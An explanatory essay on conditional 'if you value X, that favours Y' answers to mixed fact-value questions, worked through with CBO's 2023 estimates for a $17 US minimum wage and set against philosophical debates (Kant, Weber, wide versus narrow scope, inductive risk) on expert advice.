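# Conditional "if you value X" answers to questions that mix facts and values

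## What a conditional answer is

A conditional answer is a reply of the form "if you value X, that favours Y". People give such answers to questions that facts alone cannot settle, such as whether a city should build on its parkland, whether a patient should risk an operation, or whether a government should raise the minimum wage. The speaker explains which option each value favours and leaves the choice of value to the person who asked. Economists, doctors and civil servants have long answered some questions this way, and philosophers have long argued over whether they should. That argument now extends to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people ask them political questions and their developers need some way of replying to millions of users who disagree.

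### The parts of a mixed question

A mixed question is one whose answer depends on both an empirical claim and a value judgment. "Should Congress raise the minimum wage to $17?" is a mixed question, whereas "How many jobs would a $17 minimum wage eliminate?" is purely empirical, even though economists dispute the answer. An argument for raising the wage has three parts. The empirical link is the factual claim that the policy promotes some value, and by how much, such as the claim that a higher minimum wage would lift a certain number of people out of poverty. The value premise is the claim that reducing poverty matters more than whatever the policy sacrifices. The conclusion is that Congress should raise the wage. In a conditional answer, the speaker asserts the empirical link, states the value premise as an "if" clause, and draws the conclusion only on that condition. A speaker who drops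 the "if" gives a verdict, which is a statement of what should be done that does not depend on the asker's values.

The conclusion needs both facts and values. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morals move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. Philosophers still argue over whether there are exceptions. John Searle proposed that if Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that he ought to pay. That kind of exception doesn't help with a $17 minimum wage, which nobody has promised. Values alone don't support a policy conclusion either. Milton Friedman argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1966; first published 1953) that every policy conclusion rests on a prediction about what will happen if we do one thing rather than another. He added that two people can agree on all of a law's effects and still disagree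 about whether to support it.

Immanuel Kant gave the classic analysis of the "if" form in 1785. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, he wrote that all imperatives command either hypothetically or categorically. A hypothetical imperative presents an action as a means to something else that a person wants, while a categorical imperative presents it as necessary in itself. "Do not make lying promises, or you will ruin your credit" is hypothetical; "do not make lying promises", with nothing further understood, is categorical. A hypothetical imperative applies only to people who will its end. If they are rational, they also will the indispensable means within their power, and if they give up the end, they are free of the command. The end need not be good. Kant thought the physician's instructions for curing a patient and the poisoner's for killing one were equally good as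 instructions. A conditional answer is a weaker form of hypothetical imperative. It is more accurate to say that an end "favours" a policy than that it "requires" one, because a policy is seldom the indispensable means to anything (Congress could also reduce poverty with tax credits) and usually serves one end at the expense of another. Not every verdict is a categorical imperative, since someone who says "raise it" may have an unstated end in mind, such as less poverty. Kant himself worried that commands which look categorical may all actually be hypothetical.

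### A worked example: the US federal minimum wage

The federal minimum wage in the United States has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. The newest official estimate of the effects of raising it was published in December 2023 by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that projects the effects of bills for Congress and makes no recommendations about them. *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) covers a bill that would have raised the minimum in yearly steps to $17 by July 2029. Without the bill, 8.9 million workers would have earned less than $17 an hour that year. On CBO's average estimate, the bill would have reduced employment in 2029 by 0.7 million people (0.4 percent of the workforce) and the number of people in poverty by 0.4 million.

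CBO's estimate of 0.7 million lost jobs is the mean of 1,000 simulations. The median is lower, 0.5 million, because a modest chance of very large losses pulls the mean up. CBO gave a one-third chance to a loss of between zero and 0.5 million jobs, and another third to a loss of between 0.5 and 1.4 million. The remaining third covers larger losses and the possibility that employment rises.

The job figure also describes an average week, so it doesn't show who is out of work or for how long. CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, an interactive tool last updated in January 2024, describes two extremes. A small group of workers might lose their jobs indefinitely and never receive the higher wage, or a large group might move in and out of work, with short spells of joblessness and better pay in between. The same job figure is consistent with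 both, though they would affect workers very differently. The poverty figure is a net one too, since some families rise above the poverty line because a member's pay increases, while a smaller number fall below it because a member loses a job.

CBO projected that from 2024 to 2033 workers employed at the higher wages would gain $238 billion and that lost employment would cost workers $86 billion. The poorest fifth of families would receive most of the gains from higher wages and bear most of the losses from joblessness, with the gains larger in total. The richest fifth would bear most of the cost of lower business income and higher prices. In the agency's interactive tool, average income across all families generally falls slightly, even as poverty falls.

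Economists dispute the job losses. Neumark and Shirley (2021), in *Myth or Measurement*, assembled the published US studies, in most cases asked the researchers which estimates were central, and found "a clear preponderance of negative estimates", especially for teenagers, young adults and the less educated. Dube and Zipperer (2024), in *Own-Wage Elasticity*, collected 88 studies and measured the percentage fall in employment for each one percent that a minimum wage adds to affected workers' pay. The median among the 72 studies in academic journals was −0.13, which means that job losses cancel about 13 percent of the potential gain in earnings. The two reviews are more compatible than they sound, because −0.13 is also a negative estimate, and Neumark and Shirley mostly examined the sign of the effect while Dube and Zipperer examined its size. CBO's estimate of the losses is well above that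 of the median study. Its $86 billion of lost pay is roughly a third of the gains, although the two ratios are calculated slightly differently.

Economists disagree more sharply over method. An influential 2019 study compared states that raised their minimum wage with states that did not, over a window of years around each of 138 increases, and found no net loss of jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reran that design on nearly the same data. The 2019 study had divided employment by each state's current population. They report that population also tends to fall after a minimum wage increase, so the ratio can hold steady while jobs disappear. When they held population constant, they found significant job losses. The dispute is unresolved, so quoting 0.7 million as a settled fact overstates what economists know.

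The estimate is also getting old. Congress did not pass the bill, and because wages have kept rising, a $17 minimum that took effect later would affect fewer people. The proposal now in the news would require large employers to pay $25 by 2032 and other businesses to do so by 2039, according to The Daily Signal's *Democrats’ Minimum Wage Hike Would Make Life Less Affordable*. The CBO figures are for a different policy, so a careful speaker would not apply them to this one.

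Friedman thought nearly all of the quarrel was about facts, and his example was the minimum wage. Both camps wanted a "living wage" for everyone, but supporters predicted that the law would reduce poverty and opponents predicted that it would increase it. Some current rhetoric fits his description well. The Economic Policy Institute's *The new Congress can't tackle affordability without raising the minimum wage* (November 2026) bases its case for a rise on affordability, and a complaint against the $25 plan in the conservative Daily Signal is also about affordability. Both sides appeal to the same value but predict different effects. But Friedman's argument assumes that people agree on the objective, and a "living wage" for all, a phrase he admitted was ambiguous, is too loose an objective to determine how many jobs are worth giving up for it. Even if everyone accepted CBO's averages, which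 imply seven fewer jobs for every four people lifted out of poverty, reasonable people would still weigh that exchange differently, and another regression would not tell them how to weigh it.

Here is the conditional answer that the figures support:

> The Congressional Budget Office estimated in December 2023 that raising the federal minimum wage to $17 by 2029 would leave about 700,000 fewer people in work and about 400,000 fewer in poverty. Economists dispute the job losses, and many studies find little or no effect. If you care most about reducing poverty, or about the incomes of the poorest fifth of families, the estimate favours the rise. If you care most about keeping young and less educated people in work, it counts against the rise, though less so the smaller you think the job losses would be. It also counts against the rise if you care most about average income across all families.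 If you care about both poverty and jobs, your answer depends on whether you think lifting four people out of poverty is worth losing seven jobs.

The last sentence of that answer directs the reader to the switch point, the relative weight of two values at which the favoured policy changes. The answer is also incomplete, because it includes only values that CBO's figures bear on. Some people think the state should not forbid a wage that employer and worker both accept, and they hardly need the figures. Others think a full-time job should cover a family's basic needs. Senator Chris Murphy used roughly that argument for $25, saying that a worker with one dependent cannot manage on less.

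### Four other replies to the same question

A speaker who did not want to answer conditionally would have several other options.

| Reply | What the speaker might say |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict | "Yes. Congress should raise it to $17." |
| Balanced answer | "Supporters argue that a rise would lift pay and reduce poverty. Opponents argue that it would cost jobs and push up prices." |
| Clarifying question | "Which worries you more, people in work who are still poor, or people who can't find work?" |
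| Refusal | "I don't give opinions on political questions." |

A verdict tells the user what the speaker would do after weighing everything, including considerations the speaker might struggle to put into words. None of the other replies offers this, and it may be all that matters to someone who has to vote on Tuesday. But a bare yes doesn't show how the speaker reached it. The Economic Policy Institute piece is a verdict with reasons attached, and it calls the minimum wage "one of the most direct levers Congress has" for raising workers' incomes. Ben Zipperer, who wrote it with two others, also co-wrote the review with the 13 percent figure. Presumably a low estimate of job losses and a strong concern for workers' pay both went into the conclusion, but someone who heard only the conclusion could not tell how much each contributed, or whether to discount the conclusion because they disagreed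 with one of them.

A balanced answer gives each side's arguments without saying which value leads to which policy. It tells the user who says what, which helps in following a news report or understanding a relative. It is a different kind of reply from the conditional answer above, even if it contains all the same numbers. A user who reads that "opponents argue that it would cost jobs" does not learn whether opponents and supporters disagree about the forecast or about priorities, and so cannot work out which side to join.

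Only a clarifying question lets the speaker learn something from the user. The user might name a value the speaker would never have listed, such as the survival of small shops on the high street, and the speaker can then give a short reply about that value instead of a long one covering several. Until then, the user learns nothing about the minimum wage except that the speaker thinks the answer depends on the point in the question. Some people will not have an answer ready, since a person can care about the working poor and the unemployed without ever having ranked them.

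When a speaker refuses to answer, the user learns where the speaker's help stops and can look elsewhere without wondering whether the speaker has nudged them. This is useful when the speaker has a great deal of influence or an interest in the outcome. But refusal works poorly for a mixed question, because the speaker withholds the empirical link along with the value judgment, and people of every political persuasion could have used that link.

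The conditional answer is the only one of the five that shows the user which facts bear on which values. Two people who weigh poverty and jobs differently can both use it, and so can one person whose priorities later change. It also shows where new evidence would matter. If Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez are right, someone who puts jobs first has a stronger reason to oppose the rise, while someone who cares only about the poverty count needs to know whether the gains still exceed the losses. A user who hasn't settled which matters more will understand the question better but still have no decision.

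In practice, speakers combine these. They might ask a clarifying question and then answer conditionally, or give the whole conditional answer and finish with "I put poverty first, so I would raise it". A reply that ends that way is a verdict, because the speaker says what should be done regardless of the asker's values, but the speaker also states the value premise behind it.

Conditional answers face four main objections. They imply relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to a standpoint and that no standpoint is correct, because they leave the value premise open. They put the same "if" before every value premise, so the user cannot see which ones are fringe, either in the sense that few people hold them or that nobody can defend them. They frustrate people who ask what should be done, because those people want a direct answer. And they let whoever chooses the listed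 values decide the outcome while appearing to leave it to the user.

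## What "if you value X, support Y" asserts and when it is false

"If you value reducing poverty, support a $17 minimum wage" could mean at least three things. The speaker might mean only that the fall in poverty counts in favour of the increase. They might mean that the increase is the best available policy for someone who cares only about reducing poverty. Or they might mean that it is the best policy for someone who cares about poverty, jobs and perhaps other things, and trades them off at a stated rate.

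| Reading | What the speaker claims | What would make it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts in favour | The rise reduces poverty, which is a point for it | Poverty stays the same or goes up |
| Best if only poverty matters | No available policy reduces poverty more | Another policy reduces poverty more |
| Best at stated weights | No available policy does better once you weigh poverty against the other values at those rates | Another policy, or doing nothing, does better at those rates |

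A policy can serve a value without being the best option for someone who holds it, even when nobody disputes the numbers. On CBO's average estimate, the rise would lift 0.4 million people out of poverty, which counts in its favour. But suppose Congress could instead pass a tax credit that lifted a million people out of poverty. Someone who cared only about poverty should then prefer the credit, so it would be false that the rise is best for them, even though it would do as much good as before. Someone who also strongly disliked higher taxes might still do best with the rise.

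With jobs as the value, the sentence becomes "If you value jobs, support the rise." CBO expects the rise to reduce employment, so someone who cared only about jobs should oppose it. But a person who values jobs can still do best by supporting the rise if they also put enough weight on poverty. The sentence is true of that person, given those weights, but saying it would be misleading because listeners would take it to mean that the rise helps employment.

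Even a very weak reason counts in favour of a policy. In *Instrumental Mythology*, the philosopher Mark Schroeder (2005) tells his readers that they have a reason to eat their cars, since a car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. He agrees that this is about as poor as reasons get. He argues that it sounds absurd because we talk about reasons to decide what to do, so listeners assume that any reason a speaker mentions is strong enough to deserve attention. This is an example of implicature, which is what a speaker suggests beyond what the words state. Conditional answers have the same implicature. If a minimum wage lifted one family out of poverty, "if you value reducing poverty, that favours the rise" would be literally true but would mislead most listeners about the size of the effect. The speaker can prevent this by saying how many families it lifted out of poverty.

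The claim that a policy is best if only one thing matters has a different weakness, which is that it applies to hardly anyone. A person who cared only about poverty might well want to confiscate every large fortune. In ordinary speech, people allow for other considerations without saying so. Evers, in *Two objections to wide-scoping*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants to open a safe and is told to use a Phillips screwdriver. Dynamite would also open the safe, but it still seems true that they ought to use the screwdriver, and Evers concludes that this depends more on whether the means is efficient than on whether it is necessary. Calling a screwdriver more efficient than dynamite presumably takes into account the noise and whatever is in the safe. People who say "if you care most about poverty" usually allow for other concerns in a similar way, and the listener has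 to guess how much.

### Weights and the switch point

A speaker who states the weights removes the guesswork. The simplest way to do this is with an additive model, which scores each policy by multiplying its effect on each value by the weight of that value and adding up the results:

score of Y = (w₁ × e₁) + (w₂ × e₂) + … + (wₙ × eₙ)

Here e₁ is the effect of policy Y on the first value, in some unit, and w₁ is how much one unit of that effect matters to you. The best policy has the highest score.

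For the minimum wage, let P be the number of people who leave poverty and J the number of jobs lost. Let a be the weight you put on one person leaving poverty, and b the weight you put on one job. Leaving the law alone changes nothing, so it scores zero. The rise scores aP − bJ, and it beats leaving the law alone when

aP − bJ > 0, which is the same as a > (J/P) × b.

CBO's averages are 0.7 million for J and 0.4 million for P, so the switch point, J/P, is 1.75. The rise is the better choice if lifting one person out of poverty matters to you more than 1.75 times as much as one job, and the worse choice if it matters less than that.

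Some conditional answers that sound harmless are false on this arithmetic. One example is "if you care more about reducing poverty than about saving jobs, support the rise". Someone who thinks lifting a person out of poverty matters 1.5 times as much as saving a job does care more about poverty, person for person, but should oppose the rise, because it eliminates more than 1.5 jobs for each person it lifts out. The weights also need units. "I care twice as much about poverty as about jobs" could mean twice as much per person or per percentage point, and these differ because one percent of the workforce is a different number of people from one percent of the population.

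The switch point depends on the estimates used. With P held at 0.4 million, it would be 1.25 at CBO's median estimate of 0.5 million lost jobs and 3.5 at 1.4 million, a loss that CBO thought high but quite possible. In practice, fewer lost jobs would also mean fewer families pushed into poverty, so the true spread is probably wider. For someone who accepts the additive model, CBO's mean is a better figure than its median, because the score is linear in P and J and the expected score therefore depends only on their averages. Someone who fears a very large loss of jobs out of proportion to its size needs a different formula, in which each further job lost counts more than the last.

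The model also goes wrong if the values overlap. CBO has already subtracted families made poor by a lost job from its poverty figure, so someone who minds job losses only because they make people poor should set b close to zero to avoid counting them twice. Someone who also minds the idleness and lost skills should set b to reflect only those further harms. More values make the sum harder to present, because with three the switch point becomes a line, and how a speaker divides up the list can affect how much weight people give each item.

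### When the weights agree, and when they do not apply

Sometimes every way of weighing the values favors the same policy. If economists who find no net job losses are right, J is zero, and the rise beats leaving the law alone for anyone who gives poverty any weight, however much they care about jobs. It would then be false to say "it depends whether you put poverty or jobs first", because those two values don't conflict over the rise.

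More often the agreement holds only within a range. Suppose a speaker is willing to assume that lifting one person out of poverty is worth between two and five jobs. In millions of jobs, the rise scores (2 × 0.4) − 0.7 = 0.1 at the bottom of that range and (5 × 0.4) − 0.7 = 1.3 at the top. The score changes in a straight line between the two, so if it is positive at both ends, it is positive throughout. The speaker can then say that on CBO's average figures the rise beats leaving the law alone, without asking which weight the listener holds. The range is itself a value judgment, though, so the speaker should state it. The speaker may also still need an "if" about the facts, because if the true job loss were 1.4 million, the switch point would be 3.5, which is inside the range.

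Additive scoring does not suit people who treat a right as an absolute limit, such as those who think the state may never forbid a wage that both sides accept. If each forbidden agreement counted as a very large harm, equal to a thousand lost jobs, a large enough fall in poverty would still outweigh it. An infinite weight doesn't fit their view either. It would give a $10 minimum and a $17 minimum the same score of minus infinity, although the $10 minimum forbids fewer agreements. It would also require them to violate one person's right to prevent two similar violations, which they will refuse to do.

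Philosophers call this kind of limit a side constraint. People who accept one rule out the forbidden options before comparing the rest, so the conditional answer for them needs no estimate of the effects. If you think the state may never forbid a wage that both sides accept, you should reject both the rise and the existing $7.25 minimum, however many people the rise would lift out of poverty.

### Does valuing X mean that you ought to do Y?

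Giving Y a high score is not the same as telling someone to do it, but "support Y" and "you ought to do Y" both sound like instructions. Philosophers disagree about what "if you value X, you ought to do Y" commits a speaker to. They describe the disagreement in terms of scope, which is how much of the sentence "ought" governs.

- Narrow scope: if you value X, then you ought (to do Y).
- Wide scope: you ought (to do Y if you value X).

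On the narrow reading, anyone who values X ought to support Y. On the wide reading, they can meet the requirement either by supporting Y or by no longer valuing X.

The difference matters most when X is immoral. Evers borrows an example from Matthew Bedke: "If you want to kill Bill, then you ought to poison his drink." If you do want to kill Bill, the narrow reading implies that you ought to poison his drink, which is plainly false. The wide reading implies only that you ought not to combine wanting Bill dead with leaving his drink alone, and you can comply by no longer wanting to kill him. Policies raise the same problem. "If you want to keep poor families out of your suburb, you ought to support a two-acre minimum for building plots" may be correct about what the rule would do, but wanting to keep poor families out doesn't by itself give anyone a duty to support it.

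John Broome argues in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?* (2005) that an end may be "pointless, stupid or harmful", and that you can't give yourself a reason to pursue it merely by adopting it. Rationality requires you to satisfy the whole conditional that if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary to it, you intend the means. Broome denies that this requirement, together with your intending the end, gives you a reason to intend the means. He compares the inference to a fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Ann is a wife, she is married. It doesn't follow from her being a wife that she is necessarily married, since she could have stayed single.

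Joseph Raz argued that if you have a reason either to drop the end or to take the means, you have a reason to do each. Broome replies with a counterexample. Suppose you have good reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon. Eating the meal in front of you would prevent the hunger, and so would killing yourself, but you have no reason at all to kill yourself.

I find the objections to the wide reading nearly as strong.

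Way's *The Normativity of Rationality* surveys several objections to the wide reading. Niko Kolodny and Schroeder both object that it treats every way of becoming coherent as equally good. A voter might intend to help reduce poverty and believe that backing a higher minimum wage is the only way she can, yet not intend to back it. She could become coherent by deciding, without evidence, that the minimum wage has nothing to do with poverty. That would satisfy the wide requirement just as well as deciding to back a higher minimum wage, but it is a much worse response.

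Kieran Setiya objects that the unwanted "ought" comes back for anyone who cannot give up the end. In his example, a smoker cannot give up either the intention to smoke or the belief that smoking requires buying cigarettes. The smoker can then be coherent only by intending to buy them, so it seems that the smoker ought to. The same reasoning would imply that a murderer who cannot stop intending to kill Bill ought to fetch the poison. Kolodny also doubts that coherence is worth anything in itself, and finds it "outlandish" to rank "psychic tidiness" with pleasure, friendship and knowledge. Broome is agnostic about whether we always have a reason to do what rationality requires.

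Another objection, from Evers, bears more directly on policy. In the example, Jamie will die without a certain medicine, and the most effective way to get it is to steal it from a neighbour who needs it just as badly. On the wide reading, "if you want Jamie to survive, you ought to steal the medicine", combined with the claim that you ought not to steal it, implies that you ought not to want Jamie to survive. That is absurd, especially since you could borrow money and buy the medicine. A parallel argument applies to raising the minimum wage. If you value reducing poverty, you ought to support the rise; you ought not to support it, because it eliminates too many jobs; therefore you ought not to value reducing poverty. No sensible opponent of the rise would accept that conclusion. The problem comes from the word "ought", and a speaker can avoid it by saying that reducing poverty "favours" the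 rise.

Schroeder thinks the narrow reading may hold even in the odious cases if "you ought to" becomes "there is a reason for you to". Most people feel sure that an aspiring axe-murderer has no reason to sharpen his axe. Schroeder distrusts that feeling because very weak reasons sound like no reason at all, as in the example of the iron in the car. The murderer may have a reason so weak, and so heavily outweighed, that nobody would normally mention it. This makes the narrow reading easier to believe, but also makes it a very weak claim.

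In a later paper, *hypothetical imperatives: scope and jurisdiction* (2012), Schroeder argues against the wide reading with an example about traffic law. New York bans right turns at red lights. A driver can avoid breaking the ban by waiting for green or by leaving New York, but only the driver who waits has complied with it. The driver who leaves is no longer subject to it, just as a driver in Cairo never was. Schroeder suggests that people similarly commit themselves to the means when they adopt an end, and release themselves from that commitment when they drop the end. He adds that on Kant's view there are limits to what people can require of themselves, which might rule out the poisoner's commitment.

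Someone who answers policy questions can stay out of this dispute by making only the factual claim. Spielthenner (2013), in *On Normative Practical Reasoning*, points out that many sentences containing "ought" are statements of fact. "Jones ought to get a haircut", said of a man with a job interview, may mean only that he won't make a good impression without one. You can believe that without caring whether he gets one. Evers reaches a similar result by treating "ought" as relative to a standard, an approach that Stephen Finlay has also developed. You ought to poison Bill's drink relative to rules of efficiency alone, but doing so is still morally wrong. On either account, even when X is odious, a conditional answer can be true without giving anyone a reason to act on it.

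A blog post, *hypothetical imperatives* (2010), takes the opposite approach and includes the moral test in the "if" clause. "If you want to torture children, you should volunteer as a babysitter" becomes "if you rightly want to torture children, you should volunteer as a babysitter". Nobody can rightly want that, so the advice applies to no one. The drawback of using this wording in a conditional answer is that "if you rightly value X" implies that some values are mistaken, and the asker will want to know which.

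### When the factual claim already contains a value

The empirical link between X and Y often contains a value judgment itself. To test whether "higher pay increases workers' welfare," for example, a researcher first has to decide whether welfare consists in pleasant feelings, satisfaction with one's life, or functioning well. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls this a mixed claim, meaning an empirical hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgment. A mixed claim has the value judgment inside the statement of the facts, whereas a mixed question such as "Should Congress raise the minimum wage?" needs one to get from the facts to a policy.

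Ernest Nagel proposed a way to remove it in *The Structure of Science* (1961). He distinguished appraising something, or judging it against an ideal you endorse, from estimating how far it has the features that some ideal specifies. A doctor can establish that a patient's blood has the features of anaemia without judging whether anaemia is bad. Alexandrova shows how scientists could apply this distinction to mixed claims by turning them into conditionals. "Happiness is not always conducive to well-being" becomes "if well-being means functioning well in many areas over a whole life, happiness can impede it". The claim about pay becomes "if welfare is defined as X, higher pay increases welfare". A speaker can assert either conditional without endorsing the definition in it.

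Alexandrova objects that this only moves the value judgment, because somebody still has to choose the definitions. Scientists could adopt whatever the community they study means by well-being, but its members disagree, and choosing how to settle their disagreement is itself a value judgment. They could report results for every definition, but the list has no natural end. Psychologists mainly use three, while religious and philosophical traditions have also identified well-being with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. Scientists could instead leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but similar choices recur throughout the research. For instance, researchers studying child well-being must decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Handing those choices over would also waste what scientists have learned. Developmental psychologists, for example, consider attachment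 crucial to a child's well-being because they know how orphans fare in institutions.

Holroyd replies in *Evaluating Alexandrova on Nagel* that scientists should rewrite mixed claims as conditionals, even though doing so would not free science of values. He thinks these two issues have been confused. If an economist asks people which class they belong to and reports that class predicts savings, a colleague who defines class by occupation may misuse the result. Adding "if class is understood as self-identification" prevents the mistake, even though the economist relied on values in choosing that measure. Holroyd also considers David Ludwig's objection that each definition contains further contestable terms, so the rewriting would never end. He answers that this is no reason to reject rewriting, just as failing to prevent every burglary is no reason to reject laws against theft.

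Holroyd's argument seems stronger for conditional answers. A speaker who writes "if welfare means income" doesn't have to pretend that the sentence is free of values, as long as the reader can see the definition and reject it. Alexandrova's point about expertise is harder to answer. Holroyd says that scientists can defend their preferred definition elsewhere in the article, but a three-sentence reply has no room for a separate defense. If specialists have good reason to prefer one definition, the speaker should say so in the reply itself.

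Even CBO's poverty estimate of 0.4 million people depends on how poverty is defined. It counts a family that moves from a dollar below the poverty line to a dollar above it, but not a family that gains $3,000 and stays below the line. Someone who thinks the $3,000 gain matters more needs a different measure of poverty, and will get a different switch point.

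## The case for answering conditionally

An economist may know far better than a voter what a $17 minimum wage would do, but that doesn't make the economist a better judge of how many lost jobs are acceptable to lift one person out of poverty. For this reason, defenders of conditional answers think experts should share what they know and let the people who have to live with the result weigh the tradeoffs.

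### Weber on means and ends

The sociologist Max Weber set out this position in 1904, in *Objectivity of Social Science and Social Policy*. When someone wants to achieve an end, scientists can tell them whether a particular means would achieve it, and so whether the end is achievable. They can predict the side effects, and so which other things the person values would suffer. They can also identify the ideals behind the end and check whether they contradict each other. But the choice belongs to the person who acts, because no amount of evidence can settle it.

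In *Science as a Vocation* (1919), a lecture to students in Munich, Weber came close to the wording of a conditional answer. He said a teacher can tell students that if they take a certain position, they will need certain means to put it into practice. If they find those means unacceptable, they have to choose between the end and the means. The teacher can confront them with this choice but should not make it for them. Weber also thought it unfair for professors to campaign in a lecture hall, where students have to sit and listen, and said they could do it in the street, where people could argue back.

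Many social scientists have since rejected Weber's position. Hammersley (2017) thinks it is mostly sound and attributes the rejection largely to misconceptions. In *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), Schurz objects to one misconception in particular, that a neutral expert may only recite facts. John Dupré argued, for instance, that science would have no practical consequences if scientists separated its factual content from its values. Schurz replies that neutral scientists can make recommendations freely, as long as they make them conditionally.

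### Schurz's hypothetical value statements

Schurz calls a conditional recommendation a hypothetical value statement. The people who will use the research supply a goal, such as reducing poverty. The scientist works out which measure is necessary for that goal, or serves it best, and gives them a recommendation that applies only to people who accept the goal. The users can then check whether they accept it.

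Scientists also have to list a measure's side effects, because a measure can work and still be a bad choice, as dynamite would have been for opening Williams's safe. Schurz admits that this is logically redundant, since anyone who accepts an end, all things considered, has already accepted the side effects of any measure it requires. But most people don't separate wanting something in itself from wanting it with all its side effects, so someone who hears only about the benefit may agree too quickly. The same distinction resolves the problem Evers raised about poverty and the minimum wage. Someone who opposes the rise can value reducing poverty in itself and still think it doesn't justify losing 700,000 jobs.

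Schurz also puts the weight of each side effect into the "if" clause, so the recommendation holds only for people who weigh the side effects that way. Where the public is deeply divided, he wants experts to repeat the exercise with the weights each major group would use.

Schurz's main example is the Covid-19 advice of the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. In December 2020 it declared a hard lockdown "absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view". Schurz objects that no scientific finding could show this, since some people would give up months of sport, culture and company for a modest gain in safety and others would not. The statement also failed to compare the harms of a lockdown with its benefits. In his view, the academy did better in November 2021, when it presented two options, a strict lockdown for everyone or restrictions on contact for unvaccinated people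 only. A citizen who preferred the narrower restrictions could now disagree with the academy without denying any science. Schurz is a little generous in counting this as conditional advice, because a conditional answer must also explain which priorities favour which option.

Some philosophers would let scientists use values in their work if those values are democratic. Schurz doubts that this settles much in a polarised country, where left and right both claim to speak for democracy. The proposal would also imply that scientists should rewrite their textbooks whenever an election changed which values prevailed. He also objects to scientists using their own values, because surveys find that academics are well to the left of the public.

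Schurz also believes that nobody can establish basic values as objectively as scientists establish facts, but the case for conditional answers doesn't depend on that. Someone could believe there is a correct way to weigh poverty against jobs and still doubt that training in economics reveals it.

### Carrier's policy packages

Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, starts with a case in which purely factual advice failed. In 2001 Germany's Radiation Protection Commission examined the evidence on whether long-term mobile phone use was harmful. It refused to recommend lower radiation limits as a precaution, because its members thought politicians should decide how much protection people ought to have. Carrier agrees that scientists have no authority over such choices, but he thinks the commission's restraint made its advice politically useless.

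His solution is to presuppose a value without promoting it. An adviser can work out what to do on the assumption that public health comes first, and take no position on whether it should. In *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006), Mongin compares this to acting. An actor who plays Hamlet utters Hamlet's sentences with their original meaning, but doesn't make Hamlet's judgments. Economists who call a policy "good" are sometimes in a similar position.

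Someone who reads a policy report may not realise that the adviser is assuming a value only for the sake of argument. Carrier therefore wants advisers to state the value as a premise, separate from the facts. Alternatively, a government can set the goal itself and commission advice on how to reach it, as governments have done with climate change.

An adviser who presupposed only one value would still steer everyone toward the policy that serves it. So Carrier's last step is to draw up several policy packages, each based on a different value. In his example, a government facing an aggressive virus could emphasise public health, a strong economy or individual liberty. One could imagine a health package that might close schools and restaurants early, an economic package that might keep workplaces open with regular testing, and a liberty package that might rely on advice and voluntary isolation.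 Carrier requires each package to be feasible, factually reliable and consistent in its values, and to account seriously for its side effects, so the liberty package would have to include an honest estimate of the extra deaths.

Offering several packages also protects the adviser's independence. Advisers who work only toward the government's goals can't show it what it has overlooked, and Carrier wants advisers to resist politicians who press for a single clear recommendation. He borrows Roger Pielke's label "honest broker" for an adviser who widens the range of options. Pielke calls a scientist who campaigns for one option an "issue advocate", and Carrier doesn't object to such campaigns as long as nobody presents them as scientific advice. Like Weber, he allows advisers to say when people's goals conflict. Climate scientists can point out, for example, that the Paris temperature targets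 are incompatible with a way of life that runs on fossil fuels.

The dispute over discount rates in climate economics shows what a separate premise can achieve. Economists discount future costs, which means that they count a dollar of damage later as less than a dollar today. In 2006 and 2007 William Nordhaus used a rate of 6 percent and concluded that spending heavily on the climate now would not pay off. Nicholas Stern used 1.4 percent and concluded that it would. Damage of D dollars in t years, discounted at a rate r, counts today as

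D / (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 6 percent, a million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $2,900 today. At 1.4 percent, it counts as about $249,000, over 80 times as much. Nordhaus had taken his rate from market interest rates, so it looked like a fact. Stern objected that the rate determines how present and future generations share the burden, so economists should defend it on moral grounds. Nordhaus then made the rate an adjustable setting in his model and labelled the low value "Stern-discounting". Anyone can now use the model to see what follows from either view of future generations.

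But that happened only because Stern noticed the value judgment. Mongin argues that value judgments in economics are common and hard to spot, and that economists can't always separate them from factual ones. Carrier replies to a similar worry about climate models that critics can often find the hidden values, as Stern did. This is true, but it makes conditional advice depend on critics, because an adviser can't put an assumption into an "if" clause until someone has recognised it as an assumption.

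### Values in deciding how much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgments even when they stick to the facts. Evidence rarely makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. With a new virus, experts may shut down the economy needlessly if they overestimate the danger, or let people die if they underestimate it. The more the deaths matter compared with the economic damage, the less evidence experts should require before they call the virus dangerous.

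Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to the earlier stages of research. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify slides of liver tissue, some of which were unclear. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer risks overregulation, while counting them as healthy risks leaving people exposed to a carcinogen. If Douglas is right, an adviser who writes "if you value health, ban dioxin" has already relied on value judgments in stating what dioxin does.

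Gregor Betz replied that scientists can avoid the problem by hedging. They can give a range for the risk from dioxin, wide enough that nobody could reasonably doubt it, instead of declaring dioxin dangerous or safe. Politicians can then decide how much risk to accept. Betz's model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tells its authors to give a range when they can't agree on a probability, or an order of magnitude when they can't agree on a range.

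Stephen John answered that the IPCC doesn't escape the problem. It relies mainly on peer-reviewed research, which keeps out unreliable claims but also excludes important data that no reputable journal has published yet. Whoever sets that standard has decided that accepting false evidence is worse than missing true evidence. Carrier agrees with John and adds that governments have to choose some mix of cutting emissions, adapting to warming and engineering the climate. He sees no way to derive the right mix from claims so cautious that nobody doubts them.

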